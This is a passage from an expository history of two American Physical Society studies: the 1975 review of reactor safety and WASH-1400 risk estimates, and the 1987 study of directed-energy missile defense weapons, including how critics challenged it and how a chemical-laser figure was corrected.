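| Pressurizer | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Unbroken loops | 0.355 | 0.340 | 1.27 | 1.68 |
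| Broken loop, up to the break | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The large reactor and LOFT, the test reactor, had almost exactly the same steam generator volume per megawatt, and their vessels took up nearly the same share of the total volume. But LOFT had twice as much pump volume per megawatt and nearly twice as much volume in the broken loop. The vessel, pressurizer and loops (which include the steam generators and pumps) totaled 3.59 cubic feet per megawatt in the large reactor and 4.93 in LOFT. LOFT therefore had 37 percent more room for coolant per megawatt, which by itself would tend to make it easier to cool.

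Geometry was a harder problem. If engineers shrink a vessel to one sixtieth of its volume and keep the same shape, its height and width fall by a factor of about four but its surface falls by a factor of only about 15. Each cubic foot of water then touches about four times as much hot metal. LOFT was not an exact miniature, but its designers could not avoid this effect. They could not match surface-to-volume ratios while matching volumes to power, and they could not match the resistance of the pipes to flow or the ratio of the core's area to the area of the break. (The group also wrote that the ratio of vessel volume to system volume differed by roughly a factor of two. That does not fit its own table, where the figures are 0.380 and 0.366.)

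These mismatches affected the processes that worried the critics. Emergency water has to run down a narrow gap between the vessel wall and the core before it can rise among the fuel rods. On the way, hot metal may boil it, or escaping steam may blow it around the vessel and out through the break, an effect engineers call bypass. A small vessel has more hot wall for its size than a large one, so it could behave differently, and nobody knew by how much.

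For this reason the group did not treat LOFT as a proof test of emergency cooling. A good result would show only that the system worked in LOFT. The group thought LOFT was better described as a test of whether engineers understood how the separate processes worked together, and valued it for that. The planned tests mostly began with the reactor running normally, so the group recommended starting some from abnormal conditions. It also recommended trying other ways of cooling the core, such as injecting water directly into the top or bottom of the vessel.

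The FAS Public Interest Report quotes the group's view that no existing computer code could adequately describe the detailed flow in a reactor under abnormal conditions. The codes treated large regions of coolant as if they were uniform and had adjustable parameters. The group thought engineers might get a reasonable fit to LOFT by adjusting these parameters enough. But a code adjusted to fit a 55-megawatt reactor may still be wrong about a 3,300-megawatt one. The problem was worse for boiling-water reactors, which had no equivalent of LOFT.

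Many reactor designers thought these concerns mattered little because regulators already required pessimistic assumptions at every stage of the calculation. They expected better data to show that the rules were too strict. The group saw signs of general caution in the rules, but it doubted that a series of pessimistic assumptions had to produce a pessimistic result. For example, assuming that water escapes quickly leaves less of it in the core, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, which can bring in emergency water earlier. The group could not show that the rules were too lenient, and it acknowledged that it was applying very high standards. Engineers safely build many things without being able to predict every detail of how they fail, but they can usually test them at full size, which was not possible here.

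### Event trees and fault trees

The AEC was also trying to calculate the overall risk. Norman Rasmussen of MIT began WASH-1400 in 1972, with a team that eventually included 60 people. The study cost about $4 million, and its method combined two kinds of diagram.

A fault tree begins with the failure of a system and works backward to the causes. Suppose that an emergency system has two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and that both send their water through one valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. Adding the valve gives:

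1/10,000 + 1/100 ≈ 1/100

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next, with a branch each time a safety system works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), which has the NRC's replies to its critics, says that most of the important sequences have five factors: an initial failure, the failure of a safety system, the failure of the containment, the weather, and the number of people in the way. In the example, suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, that the containment fails in one core melt out of ten, that the weather is bad one time in ten, and that the wind blows toward a city one time in ten:

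1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000,000 per reactor-year

The values for the pipe break, the weather and the wind are invented, but the NRC gave 1 in 100 as typical for the safety system and 1 in 10 for the containment. WASH-1400 worked through many such sequences and added up the results.

Lewis's group thought these diagrams were useful for comparing one part of a reactor with another. In the example, a second valve would make the system far more reliable, while a third pump would make almost no difference. That comparison holds even if all the failure rates are several times too low. The group wanted the AEC to keep using the method, check the failure rates in WASH-1400 against the small accidents that had happened, and see how much the poorly understood processes affected the results.

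It had no such confidence in the absolute probabilities. It did not argue the point in detail, but the problem is that the calculation for the pumps holds only if they fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance worker's mistake, both will fail about once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as the calculation predicts.

A contractor for the Environmental Protection Agency found an example of this in the draft. WASH-1400 put the chance that a single control rod would fail to enter a boiling-water reactor at 1 in 10,000. The chance that three neighboring rods would all fail was 1 in a trillion if the failures were independent, and 1 in a million with an allowance for shared causes. Rasmussen's team treated these figures as limits and used their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in a billion. The contractor calculated that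 using 1 in a million would raise the total risk from boiling-water reactors by a factor of 30. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that 1 in a million was a very conservative upper limit. It may have been, but the limits differed by a factor of a million, and there were hardly any data for choosing a value between them.

The other problem is that analysts can leave something out. In March 1975, a month before the APS group reported, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several systems at two reactors at once. The draft of WASH-1400 had not calculated the risk from such fires. The NRC then estimated that the Browns Ferry fire had added about 20 percent to the probability of a core melt from all other causes, too little to change the study's conclusions. That estimate may be right, but the analysts did not calculate the risk until a fire had drawn their attention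 to it.

Operators' actions are even harder to model in a tree. The draft assumed that an operator would fail to start a backup shutdown system only 3 times in 100, because he just had to press a button. Reviewers checked the procedure and found that he had about ten minutes to act, had to use keylock switches, and was advised to consult his supervisor first. The NRC raised the figure to 1 in 10. Other corrections reduced the estimated risk, and the overall figure for a core melt fell slightly, from 6 to 5 in 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC regarded this as a sign that the total was stable. The small change is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the effect of errors the reviewers missed.

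The NRC also replied directly to the APS group, arguing that fault trees supplied only one of five factors, typically about 1 in 100, a modest number compared with the 1 in a billion or less that had damaged the method's reputation in earlier work. Where operating data existed, the study's predictions agreed with them to within a factor of about two. This is a good defense of the individual failure rates but a weaker one of the total, which also depended on how a containment would behave after a core melt, and no commercial plant had ever had a core melt.

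In 1977, the NRC asked Lewis to lead a review of the final WASH-1400. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound but said that the study's error bounds were greatly understated. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. This agrees with the APS group's 1975 opinion, although three of the seven reviewers had belonged to that group.

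### Recalculating the harm

The group's most concrete disagreement with WASH-1400 was about the consequences of a radioactive release. The group analyzed an accidental release from the draft, which put its probability at 1 in 500,000 per reactor-year, or once in 500 years for a country with 1,000 reactors. Both studies used the same basic references on the biological effects of radiation, so their results differed mainly because they calculated people's exposure differently.

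According to the FAS Public Interest Report, the accident would expose about 10 million people and raise each person's chance of dying of cancer by 1 in 1,000, which implies roughly 10,000 deaths. The group also estimated 3,000 to 20,000 genetic defects, compared with 310 in the draft, and 20,000 to 300,000 cases of thyroid damage.

The draft probably put cancer deaths from the same accident at a few hundred. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grouped its critics' comments on health effects, including those of the APS group, and one comment was that the draft understated cancer deaths by a factor of as much as 25 to 50. Dividing 10,000 by that factor gives 200 to 400, but this estimate is rough because the NRC did not attribute the factor to any one critic.

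For its worst case, an accident with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year, the draft predicted a peak of 110 cancer deaths a year. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's basic model, such deaths begin after a latent period and then continue at a steady rate. If they continued for 30 years, the total would be 3,300. The APS group expected about three times as many deaths from an accident 2,000 times as likely.

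To estimate deaths from delayed cancers, analysts add up the doses that everybody receives, measured in rem, and multiply the total by a risk per unit of dose. The draft assumed 100 deaths for every million person-rem. At that rate, 100 million person-rem would cause 10,000 deaths. That is an average of 10 rem for each of 10 million people, none of whom would notice any effect at the time. Because the method assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses, the result depends heavily on how many lightly exposed people the analyst counts and for how long.

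The draft counted too few of them. It assumed that people would leave the most contaminated land, but many others would go on living where contamination fell below the evacuation threshold. The APS group cited these people as a main reason for its higher estimate. Critics also pointed out that the draft stopped adding up doses 500 miles from the plant, although the cloud would travel farther.

The draft's largest single error was that it overestimated how quickly weathering would reduce the dose from radioactive cesium. Cesium settles on the ground and irradiates the people who live there for years, until it decays or the weather carries it away. The NRC named this error as the principal reason the average number of cancer deaths in its final report was about seven times the number in the draft. In the worst case, the peak rose from 110 deaths a year to 1,500, the area people would have to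 leave rose from 30 to 290 square miles, and the area needing decontamination rose from 400 to 3,200 square miles.

The NRC also changed its estimate of the risk per unit of dose. It first doubled the estimate to about 200 deaths per million person-rem by calculating doses to separate organs, then returned it to about 100 by assuming that small or slow doses do less harm. The second change was open to dispute. Because the two changes cancelled out, the increase in estimated cancers came from the exposure calculation, as the APS group had said it should.

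None of this changed WASH-1400's famous comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. But its graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, because there were no comparable figures for the delayed effects of fires or dam failures. The APS group had not independently studied early deaths. It had corrected the estimates of delayed harm, which the graphs left out, so the NRC could accept much of the correction and still conclude that reactors were comparatively safe.

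The group's figures could also support a calmer reading. About one person in five dies of cancer anyway, so an extra chance of 1 in 1,000 would be hard to detect, and doctors might never prove that the accident had caused any cancers. The group noted that a person who valued his life at $1 million would in effect be paying a tax of about $50 a year after the accident. That tax describes the same result as the estimate of ten thousand deaths, but the death toll matters more to someone deciding where to put a reactor, and the tax matters more to someone deciding whether to move away from one.

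### What the group recommended

The nine major recommendations covered the plants and the research behind them. The group wanted better control rooms with more automation, and more training on simulators that imitated accidents. It also asked for measurements of whether quality assurance worked and a new calculation of the consequences of accidents.

The study recommended research on controlled venting of the containment building. If pressure is about to burst the building, operators can deliberately release some of the gas, and they may be able to filter it first. The group also suggested looking at underground and remote sites, and at "core catchers" that would stop molten fuel from melting through the base of the building. One of the cheapest ideas was to stockpile potassium iodide pills, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid. For about $1 million, the country could store enough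 to reduce thyroid damage by a factor of ten.

The group had no way to estimate how likely sabotage was. It thought that saboteurs could do no more harm than the worst equipment failure, and that plants could be protected at reasonable cost. It proposed ways to make sure that a reactor shut down before intruders could reach vital equipment.

The group praised the AEC for becoming more open over the previous two years but wanted it to publish all its experiments and computer codes on safety. Publication was partly a technical requirement, because engineers had to be able to check each other's work if they were to agree about emergency cooling.

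For the research program as a whole, the group set out five options, which the government could combine.

| Option | Research |
|---|---|
| A | Continue the present program, with somewhat larger experiments and better computer codes |
| B | Develop other ways of coping with loss-of-coolant accidents and transients |
| C | Test whole cooling systems at a larger scale, and move toward standard reactor designs |
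| D | Improve containment, limit the consequences of accidents and plan for recovery |
| E | Emphasize remote sites and other cautious choices of location |

Option A could not solve the scaling problem, since engineers would still have to extrapolate from LOFT even if the program succeeded. Option B might avoid the problem, because a different cooling system could be easier to analyze. Option D would be useful whatever the cause of an accident. The group advised spending more on B and D if the total budget stayed the same, taking the money from A if necessary. But it thought the program was underfunded, and that with more money the government should pursue B and D fully without slowing the work on existing emergency systems.

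Option C was the most direct answer to the scaling problem and presumably the most expensive. Standard designs would allow one large test to apply to many reactors. The group recommended starting detailed planning immediately, in case the country later decided it needed such a test, but did not ask the government to build one yet.

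## The 1987 directed-energy study: the gap between what existed and what was needed

Harold Lewis's group had hesitated to use tests on a small reactor to predict how one 60 times as powerful would behave. Bloembergen, Patel and their colleagues had to judge a much larger extrapolation. The lasers and particle beams they examined fell short of what a missile defense would need by factors of about 20 to a million.

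### Why a national defense has to hit missiles early

An intercontinental missile's flight has four phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes and lift it into space. In the post-boost phase, a small maneuvering vehicle called the bus releases the warheads one by one, each inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it from heat on the way down. In the midcourse phase, the reentry vehicles coast through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States. In the terminal phase, they fall through the last 100 kilometers in less than a minute. These durations come from a later American Physical Society study, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which treats the post-boost phase as part of midcourse.

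A defender has good reasons to attack during the boost phase, when the missile is large, its exhaust is easy to see, and all its warheads are still in one place. Once the bus has released the warheads, the defender has to find them among decoys. The decoys can be as light as balloons, because with no air to slow it down, a balloon coasts along the same path as a warhead.

Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union's existing missiles could deploy half a million or more warheads and decoys. Suppose that a boost-phase defense destroyed 80 percent of the missiles before they released anything:

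500,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 100,000

The defender would then have to sort 100,000 objects in less than half an hour, or roughly 70 a second. To leave only 10,000 objects, the boost-phase defense would have to destroy 98 percent of the missiles. The group also expected the later layers to fail abruptly if too many objects got through, because sensors and computers pushed past their capacity might lose track of the whole attack.

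Lasers suited the boost phase because light crosses 2,000 kilometers in about seven thousandths of a second, while a rocket interceptor might not arrive before the missile's engines burned out. Beams might also help in midcourse by distinguishing heavy warheads from light decoys. Infrared sensors and radars mostly detect an object's surface, which an attacker can disguise. A particle beam penetrates the object and makes a heavy warhead give off radiation that a balloon would not, and a laser pulse moves a light object more than a heavy one. In 1987, experiments on this use of beams had barely begun. The group did not expect beams to matter in the terminal phase.

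The group judged the weapons against the goal of defending the entire country. It noted that defending a few hardened targets, such as missile silos, would be less demanding.

### How the group worked out the gaps

The group worked backward from the target. It estimated how much energy would disable a missile, how far away the weapon would be, how much the beam would spread or weaken on the way, and how quickly the weapon would have to move on to the next missile. According to the study's first chapter, quoted in Physics Today, the first three determine the brightness the weapon needs. The group then compared that requirement with the best performance anyone had demonstrated.

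Brightness measures how much power a beam carries in a given direction. For an ideal laser, with power P, mirror area A, wavelength λ and distance to the target R, the formulas are:

brightness = P × A / λ²

peak intensity on the target = brightness / R²

Consider, for example, a 20-megawatt chemical laser with a mirror 10 meters across and a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). At 2,000 kilometers, it could deliver at most about 5 kilowatts per square centimeter at the center of the spot. Halving the distance, doubling the mirror's diameter, or halving the wavelength would each quadruple the intensity. A designer can therefore make up for low power with a larger mirror or with more satellites at closer range, but each creates other problems.

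Aiming has to be equally precise. An error of one microradian, a millionth of a radian, moves the beam 2 meters at that distance, enough to miss the part of the missile the laser has been heating. The group therefore required the aiming error to be smaller than one microradian.

The table lists the weapons with the group's figures, with the corrected figure used for chemical lasers. The group expressed most of the gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It gave no overall factor for free-electron lasers, so the table shows the ratio of its two power figures.

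| Weapon | Demonstrated | Required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | More than 1 MW | About 20 MW | About 20 times |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kW | About 500 MW, implied by the gap | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser | 10 kJ in one pulse | 100 MJ per pulse or short train of pulses | At least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, at a wavelength of 1 micrometer | About 1 MW peak power | 100,000 to 1,000,000 MW peak power | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |
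| X-ray laser | One pumped by a nuclear explosion | No estimate | No estimate |
| Neutral particle beam | Required particle energy, at about 1 milliampere | Same energy, at 100 milliamperes | About 100 times |
| Electron beam | Guided over 95 meters | More than 1,000 kilometers | About 10,000 times in distance; at least 1,000 times in average power |

Chemical lasers, which are powered by reactions between gases such as fluorine and hydrogen, came closest to the requirement. The April 1987 version of the report gave their demonstrated power as 200 kilowatts, a factor of 100 too low, but they had already exceeded 1 megawatt. According to Canavan and colleagues, the journal version corrects the power and calls for an increase of "at least an order of magnitude." With that correction, chemical lasers no longer fit the summary's statement that every candidate needed to improve by a factor of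 100 or more, at least in terms of power alone.

But a factor of 20 understates the difficulty, because engineers could not scale up that laser's design much further, and nobody had demonstrated the different design that a bigger laser would need. Chemical lasers also have long wavelengths, so they need large mirrors. Air absorbs the light from hydrogen fluoride lasers, so they would have to operate in orbit, where designers would have to deal with exhaust gas and vibration.

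The other lasers, which had shorter wavelengths, were further from what was needed. An excimer laser uses molecules that hold together only while they are excited and give off ultraviolet light as they fall apart. The group estimated that a ground station would need pulses of 100 megajoules, ideally ten a second, which comes to a billion watts. (Canavan later disputed the energy per pulse.) The group described a way to reach these levels by combining the light from many modules of several hundred kilowatts each. But one of the techniques for combining beams needed to improve by a factor of at least 100, and nobody had kept the light waves from a large number of modules in step.

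A free-electron laser sends a beam of electrons through magnets that make them wiggle and emit light. Researchers had produced peak powers of about 1,000 megawatts this way, but at a wavelength of 8 millimeters, 8,000 times longer than the required wavelength of near 1 micrometer. Some of the physics of operating at the shorter wavelength existed only in theory. The group thought this physics had to be tested first, so the ratio in the table is a poor guide to how much work remained.

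The table also mixes space-based and ground-based weapons. The 20-megawatt chemical laser would be in orbit, perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 kilometers from its target. The free-electron and excimer lasers would stay on the ground and send their beams up to relay mirrors in high orbits, which would pass them to "fighting mirrors" closer to the missiles. The beams would lose energy and spread over this longer path. A single ground laser would also have to do the work of many satellites, so it would need an average power of a billion watts or more.

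### Particle beams

A neutral particle beam consists of fast hydrogen atoms. An accelerator can only push electrically charged particles, but the Earth's magnetic field would bend a charged beam off course. Engineers therefore accelerate hydrogen atoms with an extra electron, aim the beam, and then strip off the extra electrons. The atoms go deep into the target, so it is hard to protect with a coating.

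The group calculated that the beam would have to deliver about one coulomb of charge (before stripping, the equivalent of 100 milliamperes for 10 seconds) to damage a missile's structure. The beam would need particle energies of a few hundred million electron volts and could spread by no more than about 1.5 microradians, or 1.5 meters at 1,000 kilometers. Existing accelerators reached that energy with only a hundredth of the current. Newer ion sources could supply enough current, but nobody had yet combined that current with the required energy.

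Ten seconds per missile is also slow, since a satellite with 100 seconds to shoot could destroy only ten missiles. A much smaller dose would upset the electronics inside a missile, but the amount needed depends on the design, and the defender would find it harder to tell whether the missile was disabled.

The Earth's magnetic field also bends electron beams, and electrons can't be neutralized by stripping off an electron, as negative hydrogen ions can. A laser would have to ionize a channel of thin air for the beam to follow. The beam becomes unstable if the air is too dense, but at very high altitudes there are too few ions to guide it. Researchers had made such a channel work over 95 meters in the laboratory.

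The X-ray laser was the only weapon for which the group gave no figures. A device had produced laser light, but nobody had shown that it could be a useful weapon.

Some limits would remain even if the weapons were more powerful. Air blocks X-rays below about 80 kilometers. Below about 120 kilometers, it strips the electrons from neutral hydrogen atoms, and Earth's magnetic field then bends their path. Neither an X-ray laser nor a neutral particle beam could therefore hit a missile in the first part of its climb.

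### Mirrors, air and tracking

Even a laser with enough power would need optics that did not yet exist. The largest single mirrors telescope makers could build were about 8 meters across, and anything larger would also be hard to swing quickly from one missile to the next. The alternative was an array of smaller telescopes whose light waves were kept in step. Small motors called actuators would continually adjust the mirrors. Companies sold control systems for several hundred actuators, but a missile defense would need 10,000 to 100,000.

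The smaller mirrors inside the laser would have to survive its beam. One billion watts falling on a mirror of 100 square centimeters comes to 10 million watts per square centimeter. A coating that absorbs only one part in 10,000 still takes in 1,000 watts per square centimeter, several thousand times the heat of sunlight. Such coatings existed, and the group thought cooled mirrors promising. The large outer mirror was a greater worry, because an enemy could damage its coating with a laser at a wavelength it was not made to reflect.

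A beam from the ground would also have to pass through the atmosphere, where turbulence bends light unevenly. To correct for this, engineers would put a small laser or reflector near the relay mirror in space, measure how the air distorted its light on the way down, and give the outgoing beam the opposite distortion. The group estimated that this would take more than 10,000 actuators, adjusted about a thousand times a second. Researchers on Mount Haleakala in Hawaii had made the method work with fewer than 100 actuators and a weak beam.

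Low power was a serious limitation of that experiment. A powerful beam heats the air it passes through, and the warm air spreads the beam, an effect known as thermal blooming. The group warned that at high power the disturbance might rearrange the beam's intensity in ways that no mirror could correct, even with more actuators.

The defense would also have to know where to aim. A rocket's exhaust plume shines far more brightly than the rocket, and the rocket's position inside the plume varies with its altitude, engine and fuel. An attacker could change that position without the defender knowing. The group therefore thought the defense would need radar or laser tracking as well as infrared sensors. The defense would also have to avoid false alarms, which could set off the system in peacetime.

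### Clouds and the number of sites

Adaptive mirrors cannot help a laser under thick cloud, so a ground-based system would need several sites with different weather. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated from weather statistics that with five independent sites, at least one would be usable 99.7 percent of the time. With seven, the figure was 99.97 percent. These figures imply how often a single site would be usable. Call that probability p. All five sites are out of action only if each of them is, so:

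(1 − p)⁵ = 0.003, which gives 1 − p ≈ 0.31

(1 − p)⁷ = 0.0003, which gives 1 − p ≈ 0.31

Both calculations put a single site at about 69 percent. Two sites would give 90 percent and three about 97 percent.

The calculation depends on the weather at each site being independent, as the reactor calculation depended on the independence of two pumps. If one weather system covered every site 1 percent of the time, no number of sites would raise availability above 99 percent. The group therefore specified that the sites be farther apart than the distance over which weather is usually similar, and added that each site would need several large telescopes a few kilometers apart to cope with local clouds.

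An availability of 99.7 percent still leaves about 26 hours a year when no site works, and 99.97 percent leaves less than three. These averages are less reassuring against an enemy who can check the weather and choose when to attack. The defender would also have to pay for five to seven lasers, each of a billion watts, to have one ready for battle.

### Power and survival in orbit

The group estimated that each weapon platform would need 100 to 700 kilowatts, even in peacetime, to cool its mirrors, run its radars, communicate and hold position. That much power would require a nuclear reactor on each platform, and a defense might need a hundred or more in orbit. Nobody had worked out how to build and cool them.

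An electrically powered weapon would need far more power during a battle. The April version of the report estimated a billion watts per platform. The group later reworded that conclusion, and Canavan and colleagues record that the co-chairs estimated 200 million watts for a neutral particle beam. To supply a billion watts, a chemical rocket engine driving a generator would burn more than five tons of fuel a minute. The engine would also shake the weapon and surround it with exhaust, so designers might have to place the engine some distance away and send the power by cable or microwave.

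The group called the survival of space-based equipment "highly questionable at present." A satellite follows a known orbit for years, while a missile's boost phase lasts only a few minutes and starts at a time the defender cannot predict. A satellite's mirrors and sensors are also more delicate than a missile's casing, and an enemy can wait to attack until the satellite passes nearby. A beam weapon too weak to stop missiles could therefore still destroy the satellites meant to stop them. An X-ray laser would be especially dangerous because the nuclear explosive that powers it is light for the energy it releases, so the enemy could keep the weapon on the ground and launch it only when needed.

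The defender would be weakest while building the system, because the first satellites would be in orbit before there were enough to protect one another. Ground lasers would be few and large, and an enemy could attack them with cruise missiles or saboteurs. The ballistic missile defense would therefore depend on defenses against those threats too.

### The attacker's answers

Soviet engineers would have had at least as long to prepare for the defense as American engineers had to build it. They could add decoys, cover their missiles with material that burns away under a laser, or rotate the missiles to spread the beam's heat. They could also build boosters that burned out sooner and lower, leaving less time to shoot. The group examined this last option carefully, and Canavan himself credited it with correcting critics' earlier claims that missiles could release their warheads and decoys too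 low for the defense to reach. Air drag would interfere with a release at that height.

The group wrote that the attacker's options "may be less difficult and costly" than boost-phase weapons and might need fewer orders of magnitude of improvement. The argument about difficulty is good because a balloon is easier to make than a billion-watt laser. The argument about cost is weaker, since the group estimated no costs and shielding a missile reduces the number of warheads it can carry, so the word "may" was necessary. The society's press release, which SDIO reprinted, highlighted the report's related point that a space-based defense would be affordable only if launches became much cheaper, in which case the attacker could expect cheaper launches too.

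### What the group concluded

The group's central finding was that there was "insufficient information to decide whether the required extrapolations can or cannot be achieved." Most of the crucial components needed to improve by several orders of magnitude. They also had to improve together, since a powerful laser is useless if it destroys its own mirror. The group estimated that even in the best case, an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research.

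The study's finding was about what physicists knew in 1987. To conclude that the weapons were impossible, the group would have needed an argument that some law of nature ruled out the whole system, and it had none. The effect of air on particle beams was an argument of this kind, but it covered only part of the system. A gap of a factor of 10,000 does not prove that a weapon is impossible, because some technologies have improved by more than that, but a large gap does make prediction unreliable. Richard Zare, a member of the group, compared the problem to making a car a thousand times bigger. It is unclear whether that means its weight, its volume or its speed, and an engineer might have to rethink the whole machine.

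The estimate of "a decade or more" was the least well supported part of the conclusion. SDIO objected that the body of the report contained no analysis to justify a specific timetable, and Avizonis had raised a similar doubt. The estimate is best read as the judgment of 17 people who knew the field. It was a minimum, and it covered only the research needed for a decision. Development and deployment would come afterward.

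The first chapter did suggest a timetable for deployment. Designers of a very large system usually have to settle its technology several years before deployment, and the basic science more than ten years before. On that basis, the group judged that nobody could foresee deploying a substantial directed-energy component before 2000. It also warned that rushing to build an immature weapon for a demonstration would fix the design at a level too low for its purpose and use up money that could go to better ideas.

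### How the press reported it

Most of the first reports were accurate. The Associated Press reported that it might take a decade or more to determine whether the weapons could be used, and included the warning about haste. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page under the headline "Physicists express Star Wars doubt; long delays seen." The *International Herald Tribune* reprinted the same article under the headline "To experts, Star Wars is a dud." The headline writer had turned the group's stated uncertainty into a verdict. Physics Today's *APS Star Wars study given prominent coverage in US press* collected these examples.

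Other journalists changed the scope of the finding. A Reuters summary of the *Times* story, printed in New Zealand's *Press* as *'Star wars' obstacles thought daunting* (1987), reported that the physicists said a decade's research would show whether Reagan's "missile defence shield" was feasible. But the group had examined only beam weapons, and the shield might also use kinetic-energy weapons. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial objected mainly to the study's omission of kinetic-energy weapons, arguing that the study had nothing to do with the program's near-term prospects.

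Time's *Star Wars Hollow Promise* made a smaller change that favored the program. It said a decade or more of research was necessary "to prove the effectiveness of lasers as weapons," which assumes they would be effective. An SDIO official went further in defending the program, telling *US News* that nothing in the report "says we're completely out of our minds." The official was right about the report, but the magazine was unimpressed.

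The society itself had made the finding sound a little gloomier. The group wrote that nobody could tell whether the improvements "can or cannot" be achieved, while the society wrote in its press release that there was too little information to decide whether they "can ever be achieved." The two statements mean the same thing, but reporters on a deadline were more likely to read the release than the 424-page report.

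### What has happened since

The judgment about the year 2000 held. The United States deployed its first operational directed-energy weapon in 2014, aboard the USS *Ponce*, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some experts it cites say that the Pentagon had by then spent billions of dollars on directed-energy programs that it later cancelled. In a 2010 test, one of those programs used a chemical laser aboard a modified Boeing 747 to destroy a short-range missile during its boost phase, but the Pentagon ended the program soon afterward.

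The lasers now entering service have much easier targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the power currently feasible for American laser weapons at around 150 kilowatts. The Pentagon plans to reach 500 kilowatts between 2025 and 2030, and megawatts later. Today's lasers are less powerful than the chemical laser of the 1980s, but many run on electricity, and some fit on a military vehicle. Analysts expect lasers of about 100 kilowatts to stop drones, small boats and rockets. Some think 1 megawatt could destroy a ballistic missile, far less than the 20 megawatts in the 1987 study, which was for shielded missiles at very long range. Using lasers against missiles in the boost phase remains theoretical, and experts still disagree about whether it would be feasible or affordable.

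Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, telling senators in May 2026 that the science of laser weapons "is largely done" and that the remaining problems were in engineering and production. He may be right about lasers used against drones, but his testimony does not settle the 1987 group's questions about billion-watt beams and relay mirrors, because no one has built them.

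The forecast was correct, but that is not strong evidence that the group's physics was right. SDIO had moved its short-term plans toward interceptors before the report came out, and the Soviet Union, whose missiles the weapons were meant to stop, broke up in 1991. The decade of intensive research the group described never took place on the scale it had in mind, so nobody knows what it would have found.

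## How the numbers were attacked and how errors were corrected

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, responded to the 1987 report the day after its release. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) called the work "basically good physics" as far as it went, and objected mainly to its scope and conclusions. Three physicists then gave Congress a list of errors in the report. In *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, published four weeks after the first paper, Holmes (1987) wrote of a "damning indictment" and urged the society to withdraw the report and start again.

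### The charges of May 1987

Seitz and Wood spoke to the House Republican Research Committee on 19 May. Seitz chaired SDI's science advisory committee and had been president of the APS, the National Academy of Sciences and Rockefeller University. Wood, of Livermore, brought the statement he had written with Canavan, of Los Alamos. Wood and Canavan said they were speaking for themselves, not for their laboratories.

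Seitz told the committee that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration" in the national debate. He said it contained errors as large as a factor of 100, that all the errors made missile defense look harder than it was, and that the summary was more pessimistic than the chapters it summarized. He compared the society's publishing standards to those of German physics journals after the Nazis came to power. He repeated the technical charges in *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*, an article in a magazine for researchers.

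Wood and Canavan said the group had understated the power of existing chemical lasers by a factor of ten. They said it had also overstated the electricity needed for a particle-beam weapon by a factor of about 30, the electricity for a free-electron laser by 100, and the power of an excimer laser by 160. They attacked its treatment of Soviet countermeasures as well. Yet they concluded that nothing in the corrected report, even its decade-long time scales, would surprise people in the field. The two most detailed critics therefore disagreed little with the finding that had made the headlines. They thought an effective defense was possible within a decade, but that the early version would rely on other weapons.

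SDIO was milder in its comments on the report's release, describing the technical chapters as an objective, independent appraisal but complaining that the conclusions were subjective and "unduly pessimistic." It said that since the group had done its work, researchers had operated a free-electron laser in visible light and built a continuous ion source that produced 50 percent more current than a particle-beam weapon required. SDIO called the remaining step for particle beams, from 5 million electron volts to full energy, a modest extrapolation.

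Three days after the hearing, SDIO's Directed Energy Office noted that Wood and Canavan had questioned "some specific points", but it did not adopt their figures. It found the body of the report valuable and said it would use the report as a benchmark to measure progress. An office that believed the report's figures were wrong by factors of 100 would probably not have measured its progress against them.

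### The chemical-laser error

The critics were right about the first item on their list. The group's April summary gave a figure of 200 kilowatts for chemical lasers, but its chapter on lasers gave the correct figure of more than 1 megawatt. Wood and Canavan asked why the group had used a figure in the summary that its own members knew was out of date.

Physics Today (1987) traced the mistake to the classification review. The group had used the correct power in an early draft, but SDIO changed it. Later in the review, *Aviation Week* published the correct figure. Hiding it then served little purpose, so SDIO let the group write that the lasers had exceeded 1 megawatt. The group corrected the chapter but forgot the summary, an oversight one member called "an editorial boo-boo." The group had cited a September 1983 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* for the 200-kilowatt figure,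 so the summary, the most widely read part of the report, relied on a figure more than three years old.

The error concerned what engineers had achieved. The power that a weapon would need stayed the same:

0.2 megawatts × 100 = 20 megawatts

1 megawatt × 20 = 20 megawatts

The study group admitted the mistake in a written response on 18 June, and the July journal version had the correct figure. In the later debate, Bloembergen and Patel blamed a clerical error and the changing classification rules, while Canavan cited SDIO's position that editing was the society's job. Both accounts are fair, because SDIO's reviewers put the low figure into the text and the group was responsible for removing it.

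The correction had little effect on the study's conclusions because it applied to one type of weapon, which the group already thought less promising than the others. But it badly damaged the report's reputation, because readers could see that page 4 contradicted page 60 without knowing any physics.

### Ten disputed issues

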